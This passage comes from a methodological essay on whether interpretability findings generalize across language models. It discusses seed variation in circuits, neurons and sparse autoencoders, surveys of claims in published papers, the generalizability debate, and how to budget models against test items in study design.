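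In all four sizes, this attention rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Trott compared the curves for every pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.99 for pairs of the same size and 0.95 for pairs of different sizes. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the 14M models, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their relative depth matched poorly across model sizes. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not.

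The result on timing is convincing for these models, but the contrast with position is less sharp than it looks. Eleven of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, when little has happened yet. Curves that stay low and then rise together will correlate strongly, even if one rises twice as high as the other. And the 14M model has only six layers, so a shift from layer 3 to layer 4 is the smallest possible. On the other hand, when Trott used a different measure of previous-token attention, the positional results changed but the timing results did not.

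Larger models also had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak, all with p-values below .001. But a straight line fitted to the averages of only four sizes leaves two degrees of freedom, however many seeds each average includes. Part of the higher peak may come from taking a maximum over more heads. A 14M model has 24 heads and a 410M model has 384, so the larger model's best head would tend to score higher even if individual heads were no different.

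Trott identified the heads by their attention pattern and did not test their effect on the model's output. A head may attend to the previous token even if the rest of the network does not use the information the head passes on. The study therefore shows that the attention pattern develops at the same time across models, but not whether the heads have the same function.

The onset is similar across Pythia sizes partly because all the models train on the same data with the same batch size. Other training setups can produce a different onset. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and context length (how much text the model processes at once) predict when induction heads appear. For each of six combinations of the two, the onset hardly varied across three seeds. The figure of about 2 billion tokens is therefore specific to the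 Pythia setup, but the relationship between training setup and onset may hold more widely.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. The ability developed very similarly across the Pythia-14M seeds, but the key heads were in different layers. This extends Trott's result to another kind of head but not to other models, because both studies used the same family of seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* also repeated its analyses in Pythia-410M.

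Large-scale structure can be more stable across seeds than the timing of development. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of one model and found very similar large-scale internal structure, but two of the seeds went through a developmental stage that the other two did not.

### Similar development, different answers

The seeds in Trott's study come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much linguistic information, such as parts of speech, a simple classifier could extract from the models' internal signals. The trajectories of these measures through training correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes.

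Although the models developed in parallel during training, they ended up giving different answers to many individual questions. On multiple-choice tests, models of the same size trained from different seeds reached similar accuracy, but their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two of the 50 training runs were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in the training loss and falling performance. Both were among the ten runs at 410M, the largest size. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often such failures occur at that size, since the 95% interval is about 3% to 56%. A statistical model with normally distributed seed effects would also fit those ten runs badly, because eight are close together and two are far from the rest.

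### The same steps carried out by different heads

The best evidence in 2024 that whole circuits carry over to other models came from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. For each task and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

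They analysed the indirect-object task most closely. In Pythia, the circuit works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect which name the sentence repeats.
2. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from the repeated name.
3. *Name-mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output, while *copy suppression heads* make the repeated name less likely.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect passed through the heads assigned to each step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. These shares stayed stable through training and were also high in the larger models.

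The heads involved changed during training. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, yet the model kept performing the task. A list of heads made at 10 billion tokens would have been out of date by 40 billion, even for the same training run.

The algorithm also varied somewhat across models. The 160M model's circuit lacked duplicate-token heads, one of the types that detect repetition, but larger models had them. Copy suppression heads helped Pythia with the task, whereas the original study of GPT-2 small found that they hurt performance. The Pythia study also found that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. With at most six model sizes, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant, and only the one for the greater-than task did.

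Tigges and colleagues warned that their results came from one model family and from tasks that small models can do. They also had only one training run per size, so they couldn't separate the effects of size and seed.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since tested the effect of the seed directly on the indirect-object task, using GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seeds. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. For each subset, they ran the model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of the subset's heads with their outputs on a second prompt that had a different answer, and checked whether the model switched to the second answer. They counted a subset as sufficient if the model switched on more than 90% of 2,048 prompt pairs.

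All six models ranked the right name above the wrong one at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the five seeds needed two. That difference may come from the training recipe, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately. But when He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five seeds needed two heads and others needed three.

Comparing circuits by their number of heads can exaggerate differences between models. With a 95% threshold, if the best pair of heads works 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, the first circuit has two heads and the second has at least three. In one of the five seeds, the best pair crossed the threshold twice in the second half of training, so the circuit went from two heads to three and back while accuracy on the task barely changed.

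He and colleagues also tested how instruction-tuned models from one family recall capital cities. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed three. Because each size was trained only once, the random seed could explain this pattern as well as size could.

Evidence of different mechanisms is more convincing when models perform the same task in different parts of the network. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets. Most relied on specialized attention in layer 1, but one seed reached comparable accuracy on distant brackets using layer 0. The paper describes this as a qualitatively different circuit and leaves open why it formed.

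### Matching neurons and heads

Two models that perform the same steps may still differ in their individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same text in five models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they used 100 million tokens to find the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They subtracted the correlation the best match would have if the other model's neurons were randomly mixed together, and called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5.

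By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of these neurons had a clearly interpretable role, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the GPT-2 small seeds through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at one quarter of training to 5.7% at three quarters, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. However, universality has no natural cut-off, and the final share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

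Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons greatly changed the models' predictions, while switching off all the others had little effect. The second result is hard to believe as stated, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons. It needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that the models' predictions depend mainly on the universal neurons.

Both teams, like He and colleagues, used the same five GPT-2 small models, which Stanford researchers released in 2021. The three papers address different questions, but together they provide only one sample of five models for a claim about seeds in general.

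In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained many more models, covering 26 small GPT-style designs with 50 seeds for most and five for the GPT-2 small designs. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of a model trained from another seed for the head with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. They then averaged the similarity across seeds. In one eight-layer design, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to 0.70 in layer 5. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

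These scores are harder to interpret than Gurnee's because they don't subtract a chance level. Two unrelated heads may have fairly similar attention patterns, and picking the best match raises the score further, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that heads are 70% the same. The comparison between layers is more informative. The dip in the middle layers generally appeared in the deeper designs, and it grew with longer prompts.

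Training the deeper models with AdamW, a version of the usual training algorithm that limits the growth of the weights more effectively, made their attention heads more stable across seeds and hardly changed performance. The variation between seeds therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and an estimate from one recipe may be wrong for another.

The *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was also more stable than the heads. This may explain how models with different heads produce similar text. But Bali and colleagues compared residual streams using a different similarity measure that ignores rotations of the internal signals, so they can't say how much more stable the stream is.

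### When the instrument has a seed too

To look for features that are not confined to single neurons, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a long list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model, changing only the autoencoders' random seed.

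Each feature in an autoencoder has two sets of weights, one that detects it in the model's activations and one that writes it back. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features of two autoencoders once by each set of weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, two with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

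These percentages measure variation between autoencoders trained on the same language model, so they provide a baseline for comparing different models. If two autoencoders trained on one model share 42% of their features, a similar overlap between autoencoders trained on different models is no evidence that the models differ. A study of universality should therefore train several autoencoders on each model and treat the autoencoder's seed as a separate random factor.

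The baseline depends on the autoencoder's design and number of features. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design than with the newer one used for these figures, and less overlap when the autoencoders had more features. The larger number of features could therefore by itself explain the lower figure for Llama.

Autoencoders whose features don't match may still have found something in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which single features were unstable but the *subspaces* they occupied were reproducible. Two autoencoders may divide the same region of the model's internal signals in different ways. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays constant across seeds and moving to a more abstract description if the individual parts vary.

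### What a random-effects model can use

A random-effects analysis of models needs a quantity that researchers can measure in each model, such as onset time. Suppose nine seeds have an average onset of 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The 95% interval for the average over all possible seeds is about 850 to 1,170 steps. The interval for the onset in one new seed is much wider, about 600 to 1,660 steps, because it also includes that seed's own deviation from the average. The second interval is the range to expect for another model, provided that model comes from the same recipe.

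A list of components has no average or variance, because "layer 4, head 6" does not refer to the same thing in another model. Researchers can often replace the list with a related quantity:

| Finding in one model | Quantity that exists in every model |
|---|---|
| Head 6 in layer 4 copies the name | Share of the effect that passes through name-mover heads |
| The circuit has three heads | Success rate of the best pair of heads |
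| One neuron responds to commas | Correlation with its best match, minus the chance level |
| The head attends to the previous token | Strength of that attention, and when it appears |

Some of these replacements lose information. The correlation with the best match measures how closely a neuron corresponds to one in the other model, but not what the two neurons do. A model that never develops a mechanism has a strength close to zero but no onset time, so an average onset time describes only the models that develop the mechanism. Researchers should report the share of models that develop it separately.

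An average can also mislead when the models fall into distinct groups. If half the Pythia-14M seeds had their strongest head in layer 3 and half in layer 4, the average would be layer 3.5, which doesn't describe any of them. The bracket-matching networks have the same problem. When a seed can lead to one of two solutions, the proportion of seeds that reach each solution is more useful than an average.

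### Does interpretability need to generalize?

One objection to Trott's project is that interpretability is about individual models. A team that wants to know why one deployed model gives dangerous advice does not need a second model. Trott accepts that generalization would then not be a concern, but replies that the field has broader ambitions. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues suggested that if circuits were universal, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If circuits were mostly not universal, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

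Research on one model and research on language models in general are both legitimate. Testing GPT-2 small on a good sample of prompts is enough to show that it uses particular attention heads to identify indirect objects. To show that language models in general do it this way, researchers need to test many models.

A second objection is that automated tools can analyse each new model, which makes extrapolation unnecessary. Trott in effect concedes much of the practical point, but answers that a theory of generalization would still be valuable as a measure of scientific progress, and that researchers would need a vocabulary for the similarities and differences the tools found. He and colleagues have since shown that re-analysis can work. They registered 223 claims about circuits in seven instruction-tuned models, each stating that some set of heads, no larger than a given size, was sufficient.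 They confirmed 220 of the claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each.

Automation doesn't remove the need for statistics. The usual method is to estimate the success rates of many candidate circuits on the same prompts and report whether any exceeds a threshold. With many candidates, at least one is likely to score above its true rate. When He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best candidate's true rate, the method still gave a false positive 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. If a team runs such a tool on every new model, some apparent differences between models will come from these errors.

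The most practical objection is that developers seldom release several seeds of a model. Trott adds that the models they release reflect commercial and research interests, so they aren't a representative sample of possible models. But general claims still need evidence, even when it is hard to get. Researchers can use the open model families Pythia or OLMo 2, and a study of position doesn't need intermediate checkpoints.

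The public Pythia and GPT-2 models trained from different seeds are all small, however. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2-7B models that also differ in seed, but their checkpoints are not public. Most studies of seeds have also examined simple mechanisms that small models are likely to learn. Trott chose previous-token heads partly for that reason, and says they may give a lower bound on how hard generalization will be. Tigges and colleagues expect that more complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, so agreement on simple tasks is a poor guide to how often large models will share the mechanisms behind more complex behaviour.

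## What papers sample and what they claim

Testing a mechanism in several models is still unusual. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In the 2025 papers, most findings rest on one model and one dataset, and the broadest cover 19 models or 11 datasets.

This describes what researchers sampled. Whether they claimed more than their samples support is a separate question, and the evidence on it is thin.

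### How Modelpedia counted

The Modelpedia team scored every accepted paper by the keywords in its abstract and peer reviews. Interpretability methods such as activation patching, model names such as Llama-3, and words such as "shortcut" raised a paper's score, while phrases such as "we propose" lowered it. The team kept roughly the top 15%, or 972 papers, and used the language model Qwen3.8-27B to extract findings from them. About 45% of the selected papers contained no findings, so the result for 2025 comes from roughly 250 papers.

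This procedure favours close studies of a named model. It is more likely to leave out a paper that compares 30 "language models" without naming them in its abstract. The instructions to Qwen also defined a finding as a claim about "a specific, pre-existing model", so the one-model result is partly a product of that definition. The instructions excluded models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the work by Bali and colleagues, which used 50 seeds for most of its 26 designs, would have added nothing to the count.

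The count is also of findings, so a paper that tested several models can contribute a one-model finding. For example, one paper in the catalogue trained several models to imitate ChatGPT and asked people to rate their outputs. Qwen left out the main findings, because the researchers had trained those models, and recorded a side remark that GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the human ones. There may be errors in the other direction too, since the catalogue groups variants under one model's name, and a result that holds for several sizes of CLIP (a model that matches images to text) could count as one model.

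Claude Opus 5 checked the extracted findings and confirmed all of them, although it disagreed about the main metric for about 20%. The extraction may have been excellent or the checker too lenient, and the paper reports no comparison with human coders that could distinguish the two. The result is believable for papers that study one model's behaviour in depth, but it isn't an estimate for machine learning as a whole.

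Nor does it show that researchers overclaim, because Modelpedia doesn't record how broad each claim was.

### A survey of claims, rated by seven language models

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, did examine the claims. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and placed each one on a three-level scale of causal strength:

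1. **Association:** a signal inside the model goes along with a behaviour ("predicts", "is decodable from").
2. **Intervention:** changing the signal changes the behaviour ("mediates", "is sufficient for").
3. **Counterfactual:** the signal is what produced the behaviour in a given case, or is the only thing that could ("encodes", "the circuit").

They rated the method behind each claim on the same scale and counted a gap if the claim ranked higher than the method. For example, if a researcher trains a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal signals whether a noun is plural, and then writes that the model "encodes" grammatical number, the method is at level 1 and the claim is at level 3.

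Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings under human oversight and found a gap in 53.5% of the claims. The 95% interval runs from 44% to 63%. Joshi and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole papers, which is right, because claims from one paper resemble each other. They then had seven language models, Opus 4.5 among them, rate the same claims with the same written instructions:

| Rater | Claims rated stronger than the method |
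|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |

The raters' shares differ by up to 31 points, far more than the width of the published interval. That interval accounts for the choice of papers but treats the rater as fixed. Opus 4.5's own share fell by almost 12 points when it worked from a single fixed prompt instead of an interactive session. The seven shares average 51%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the seven raters are a sample of possible raters, the interval for the average rater runs from roughly 38% to 65%. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of the centre, but the survey can't establish whether the true share is above or below half.

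The raters disagreed mostly about what the words mean. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for the strength of the method and 0.56 for the strength of the claim. The claim ratings therefore fell below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models gave the same rating to only about a third of the claims.

The rating instructions put "encodes" at level 3, but the checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only an association. By that standard, the researcher in the plural-noun example claims nothing beyond an association. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use the word loosely. They also tried a milder coding that removed 12 of the 99 gaps because those 12 rested only on such conventions, and the share of claims with a gap fell to 47.0%. They conclude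 that 47% to 54% of claims use language stronger than the method supports, but both ends of that range come from the same set of ratings by Opus 4.5.

They rightly say that the result shows a risk that readers will misunderstand, and that it shouldn't count as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

The survey did not rate generality separately. "Removing these heads lowers accuracy in GPT-2 small" and "removing these heads lowers accuracy in language models" would get the same score, because both describe an intervention. Joshi and colleagues mention findings "generalised beyond their empirical scope" as a common pattern, but they did not count them. Modelpedia counted models but did not rate claims, so neither it nor the survey compared papers' claims with the models they tested.

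### Significance tests are a poor proxy

Other reviews check whether papers report statistical tests at all. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research* (De Wynter, 2025) used this as one criterion in assessing more than 2,000 works on language models from 2020 to 2024. It found that researchers increasingly use language models as evaluators, and increasingly claim, without support from human evaluation, that models can reason.

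*Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (Yom-Tov, 2025) examined a small set of papers from a leading conference in a neighbouring field, search technology. Of the roughly 60 papers with a table of results to compare, 25 (40%) tested for significance, and only two of those (8%) corrected for running many tests. Without a correction, 20 independent comparisons with no real differences have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Correction also matters for language models. Długosz and colleagues found eight significant drops on rewritten maths problems, but only one remained significant after correction.

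But a count of significance tests is little help in judging whether a general claim is justified. Such a review would count a test that compares repeated runs of the same items as well as one that treats items and models as samples. Several prominent benchmarks publish intervals that reflect only reruns. A paper can therefore meet a conference's requirement to report uncertainty and still leave out the largest source of it.

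### Four titles and their samples

Since neither Modelpedia nor the claim survey compared claims with samples, individual papers are the next best evidence. These four have all come up in earlier sections:

| Title | Models tested | Items tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small* (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | One task |
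| *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues) | One family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, one training run per size | Four simple tasks |
| *GSM-Symbolic: Understanding the Limitations of Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | 25 models | Templates from 100 school maths problems |
| *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and colleagues) | 12 models | Ten prompts about one plastic bottle |

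The first title matches its sample exactly because it names the model and the task, and "a Circuit" allows for other circuits. The second would match if it said "Pythia" instead of "LLM". The second paper acknowledges this limit, but people who see only the title won't know that.

The other two papers use a reasonable number of models but a narrow set of items, a problem that adding models would not fix. School word problems are a small part of mathematical reasoning, and thinking of uses for a bottle is one creative task.

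Titles have to be short, so some overreach in them is forgivable, but lack of space may not be the main cause. In the survey by Joshi and colleagues, claims went beyond what the methods supported about as often in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%). That comparison concerns causal wording, but the way papers name their populations may follow the same pattern.

### Yarkoni's argument

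*The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) extends Clark's argument about words to everything a claim is meant to cover, including tasks and research sites. Few psychologists treat these other factors as random effects, even when they clearly intend to generalize over them. A statistical test supports a verbal claim only if both refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations.

Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, illustrate this with the claim that younger people swear more than older people. The overall figures might support it only because a few young people swear a great deal, or because one swear word is popular with the young, and in either case the general claim is wrong. They also distinguish two ways researchers can miss such variation. Researchers may collect it but leave it out of the analysis, which a better analysis can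 fix. Or they may use a design that excludes it, for example by testing only one item, and then no analysis can recover it. A study of a single language model has the second problem if it makes a claim about models in general.

In the puzzle example, suppose the extra sentence has no effect on average across models, but its effect on individual models has a standard deviation of 6 points, as before. A team tests one model on 200 puzzles and runs an ordinary t-test on the differences between the plain and padded versions. The false-positive rate is the nominal 5% for a claim about this model, but about 26% for a claim about models in general. With 2,000 puzzles, the rate for the general claim rises to about 67%.

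The team can't calculate either figure from one model, which is why Yarkoni says many broad claims lack a meaningful connection to the statistics used to support them. The 5% is correct for a different population from the one in the claim, and the data provide no way to convert it.

Yarkoni's main example is a memory experiment in which people watched a video of a robbery. Those who then described the robber in words were worse at recognizing the face later. Dozens of laboratories jointly repeated the experiment on thousands of participants, all with the same video. Yarkoni re-analysed their data with an added variance term for everything the design had held constant, and the interval for the effect widened as the assumed size of that term grew. Testing thousands of participants did not reduce the uncertainty that came from using only one video.

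### Conjectures, concepts and theories

Lakens and colleagues (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reject the diagnosis. They point out that philosophy of science offers two established ways to assess how general a claim is, by trying to falsify it or by accumulating evidence that confirms it. To a falsificationist, a broad claim is a conjecture. Researchers test a prediction derived from it in one setting, and others later try to falsify the claim in other settings. The first study doesn't have to sample every setting, because it isn't meant to prove the whole claim.

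Their second argument concerns concepts such as memory or reasoning. Such a concept can be measured in countless ways, and because the full set of measures can't be defined, it makes no sense to ask for a random sample from it. They also argue that a concept is more than the collection of its measurements, so even a complete set of reasoning tests would not amount to reasoning itself.

Yarkoni had already answered an earlier criticism by Lakens in a 2020 blog post, *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*. A p-value or confidence interval is a statement about samples the researcher did not draw. Anyone who reports one is therefore reasoning from a sample to a population, and must say which population.

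Donkin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* that generality comes from a theory that explains what different settings have in common, not from seeing an effect in many of them. They consider it especially risky in psychology to expect the future to resemble past observations, because people behave differently once they know more. Language models pose a similar problem because developers train new versions to fix published weaknesses.

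### Which argument fits which claim

Yarkoni is right about any claim that involves an average or a frequency, such as "models lose about 5 points when the problem contains an irrelevant sentence". The falsificationist can call this claim a conjecture to be tested later, but the later test would need the same statistics. One model that loses nothing doesn't refute an average loss of 5 points, so the test would need a sample of models and an analysis that treats them as a sample.

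Lakens and colleagues have the better argument when the claim is that something always happens. If a researcher claims that every transformer trained on enough text develops induction heads, one clear exception refutes the claim. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find one, because the best test is the model that seems most likely to break the rule. But the researcher then has to present the claim as a conjecture and apply the p-value only to the model tested. Someone also has to run the later tests. The rerun of *GSM-Symbolic* by Długosz and colleagues appeared more than a year after the original, when the claim had already been widely quoted.

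Their argument about concepts also holds, within limits. There is no list of all reasoning tasks, so a random-effects term can't show that a set of logic puzzles measures reasoning. That takes an argument about what solving the puzzles requires. But much narrower populations can be defined, such as the puzzles a program can generate from given templates or the models on a public leaderboard. When a team makes a claim about one of those populations, the vagueness of "reasoning" doesn't justify leaving out the variation among its puzzles or models.

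Donkin and colleagues offer the best guide when researchers know the cause of an effect. For example, a developer who knows about the tokenizer problem with bracketed option letters can check a new model for it directly. Observing several models was still useful because the large differences between them showed there was something to explain. Most behaviours of language models have no such explanation yet, and for these the best available substitute is an estimate of how much models vary.

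No study can sample every factor, but that objection is rarely decisive. A factor tested at only one level adds its whole variance to the uncertainty, so its importance depends on the size of that variance. With five models and 200 puzzles, the standard error for the general claim was 3.5 points. Suppose the team used only one prompt wording. If the effect of the extra sentence varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard error is 3.7, and the team can safely ignore wording. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the true standard error is 4.6, and a second and third wording would be worth testing.

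## Designing a study that can support a general claim

These calculations are most useful before a team collects data, when it can still change how many models and puzzles it uses. The team should first write the claim, then name the populations the claim covers, then decide which factors are random, and finally divide the budget, because each choice depends on the ones before it.

### From the claim to the list of models

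"An irrelevant sentence makes language models worse at logic puzzles" is too vague to design a study around. A more useful version is "One irrelevant sentence lowers the average accuracy of chat models with public weights, released in 2026, on puzzles from our templates." From this version, the team can list the eligible models, decide that every model family counts equally, and pick one model at random from each of several families. The population of puzzles is every puzzle the templates can generate.

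A narrower population makes the estimate more precise. Judd and colleagues mention that face perception researchers often edit facial hair out of their photographs. This reduces the variation between faces and makes effects easier to detect, but the result no longer covers people with beards. Similarly, a team that uses only short puzzles gets a more precise estimate, but its result doesn't cover longer ones.

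Models and puzzles are both random factors for this claim. Prompt wording can be a fixed factor if the team uses one wording and names it in the claim. Barr and colleagues advise researchers to settle such questions before the data can influence the answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* likewise recommends setting the unit of analysis and the stopping rule in advance, and stating which models, versions and dates the claim covers.

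### Why one large sample is not enough

Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that when a study has few stimuli, its power levels off below 100% however many participants the researchers add. Psychologists often run into this limit. In one field that Judd and colleagues mention, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

Suppose people respond to photographs of two groups of faces, and the true difference between the groups is half a standard deviation. The formula in Judd and colleagues' review implies roughly these limits on power with unlimited participants:

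| Photographs in total | Photographs cause 10% of the variance | Photographs cause 30% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46% | 20% |
| 32 | 99% | 70% |

AI studies usually have the opposite imbalance, with many items and few models. In the puzzle example, five models limited the power to detect a true 5-point drop to about 30%, no matter how many puzzles the team used. Ten models raise that limit to about 65%, and the team needs 14 to reach 80%. With 200 puzzles and unlimited models, the limit is about 94%, so the shortage of models matters far more than the number of puzzles. Yet *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes running more items as the field's reflexive response to noise.

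*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a study of whether models choosing between texts favour their own. With five models as both writers and choosers, increasing the number of trials per pairing from 200 to 3,000 would raise the chance of detecting a 5-point preference from 66% to only 85%. Adding models helps more, because some of the noise comes from differences between pairings, which more trials don't reduce. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* similarly concludes that in psychology, adding people increases power more than adding trials does.

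### Dividing 1,000 pairs

Suppose the team can run 1,000 model–puzzle pairs, testing the model in each pair on a plain and a padded version of the puzzle. As before, the standard deviations are 6 points for model slopes, 20 for item slopes, 25 for the interaction and 50 for the noise.

In the variance formula, the interaction and noise terms depend only on the total number of pairs, so they are the same for every way of dividing the 1,000. The team therefore has to minimize the other two terms,

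τ²/M + ω²/N,

where M is the number of models and N the number of puzzles. The product of these two terms is τ²ω²/(MN), which is also fixed. When two positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best design therefore has τ²/M = ω²/N, or

M/N = τ²/ω².

Here the ratio is 36/400, or about one model for every 11 puzzles. With 1,000 pairs, that means 9.5 models and 105 puzzles, and ten models with 100 puzzles come very close:

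| Models × puzzles | Standard error | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 500 | 4.7 | 50 |
| 5 × 200 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 × 100 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 20 × 50 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 50 × 20 | 4.9 | 10.2 |

Doubling the number of models from five to ten hardly changes the standard error, but it narrows the interval by more than a fifth, because ten models give a better estimate of how much models differ. The interval is narrowest at about 12 models, slightly more than the rule gives, so a team in doubt should choose more models and fewer puzzles.

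The rule works well even with bad guesses. If the standard deviation of the model slopes were really 12 instead of 6, the best design would use 19 models, but using ten would make the standard error less than 10% larger. New puzzles are also a better use of money than a second run of each pair, which costs the same.

A study with too few model-puzzle pairs will have low power even with the best balance of models and puzzles. With ten models and 100 puzzles, the team would detect a true 5-point drop about 31% of the time. To reach 80%, it would need roughly 27 models and 300 puzzles, or about 8,000 pairs.

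### When each model costs extra

Adding a model often has a cost of its own, such as renting hardware or writing code to read the model's internal signals. Let this setup cost equal F pairs, and let B be the whole budget, also counted in pairs. The best number of puzzles is then

N = √((ω²B + (γ²+ σ²)F) / τ²),

where γ² is the variance of the interaction and σ² that of the noise. The number of models is B/(F + N). If F is zero, this gives the same answer as the simpler rule.

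Suppose setting up a model uses as much of the budget as running 100 pairs. With a budget of 1,000 pairs, five models and 100 puzzles are a better choice than four models and 150 puzzles. The four-model design has roughly the smallest standard error possible, 4.1 points compared with 4.2, but the fifth model narrows the 95% interval from about 11 points either way to 10.

### What to expect from the next model

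We can know the average drop precisely and still know little about any one model's drop. Suppose the true average drop is 5 points and the drops vary between models with a standard deviation of 6. If they follow a normal distribution, about one model in five does better with the irrelevant sentence than without it. A company about to adopt a model needs to know about that possibility, and a confidence interval for the average doesn't show it.

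Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, made this point about combining medical studies. They compared a set of eight real trials, whose results agreed closely, with a set of 80 invented studies, whose results conflicted. Both sets had the same average effect and confidence interval, because the larger number of invented studies made up for the disagreement among them.

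They recommended also reporting a *prediction interval*, a range for the true effect in a new study. For a new model, it is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is the 95% threshold for k − 2 degrees of freedom, with k the number of models tested. The τ² allows for the new model's own deviation from the average. If the puzzle team's estimates all came out at their true values, it would report:

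| Models × puzzles | Confidence interval for the average drop | Prediction interval for a new model's drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 200 | −3.7 to 13.7 | −17 to 27 |
| 10 × 100 | −1.8 to 11.8 | −11 to 21 |
| 100 × 1,000 | 3.3 to 6.7 | −7 to 17 |

With enough data, the team can make the confidence interval as narrow as it likes, but the prediction interval can't shrink below about plus or minus 12 points, because models differ that much. If a paper reports only "3.3 to 6.7", readers may expect a drop of that size in whatever model they use.

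Counting how many of the tested models improved, instead of using the formula, can misstate the share that truly improve. Higgins and colleagues warn against using observed effects in this way because they include sampling error and so vary more than the true effects. With 100 puzzles per model, about 27% of models would appear to improve, when the true figure is 20%.

*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains that the prediction interval relies on the true effects following a normal distribution. The interval would be misleading for the bracketed option letters, which lowered some models' scores by 40 points and barely changed others. In such a case, the team should report the two groups of models separately.

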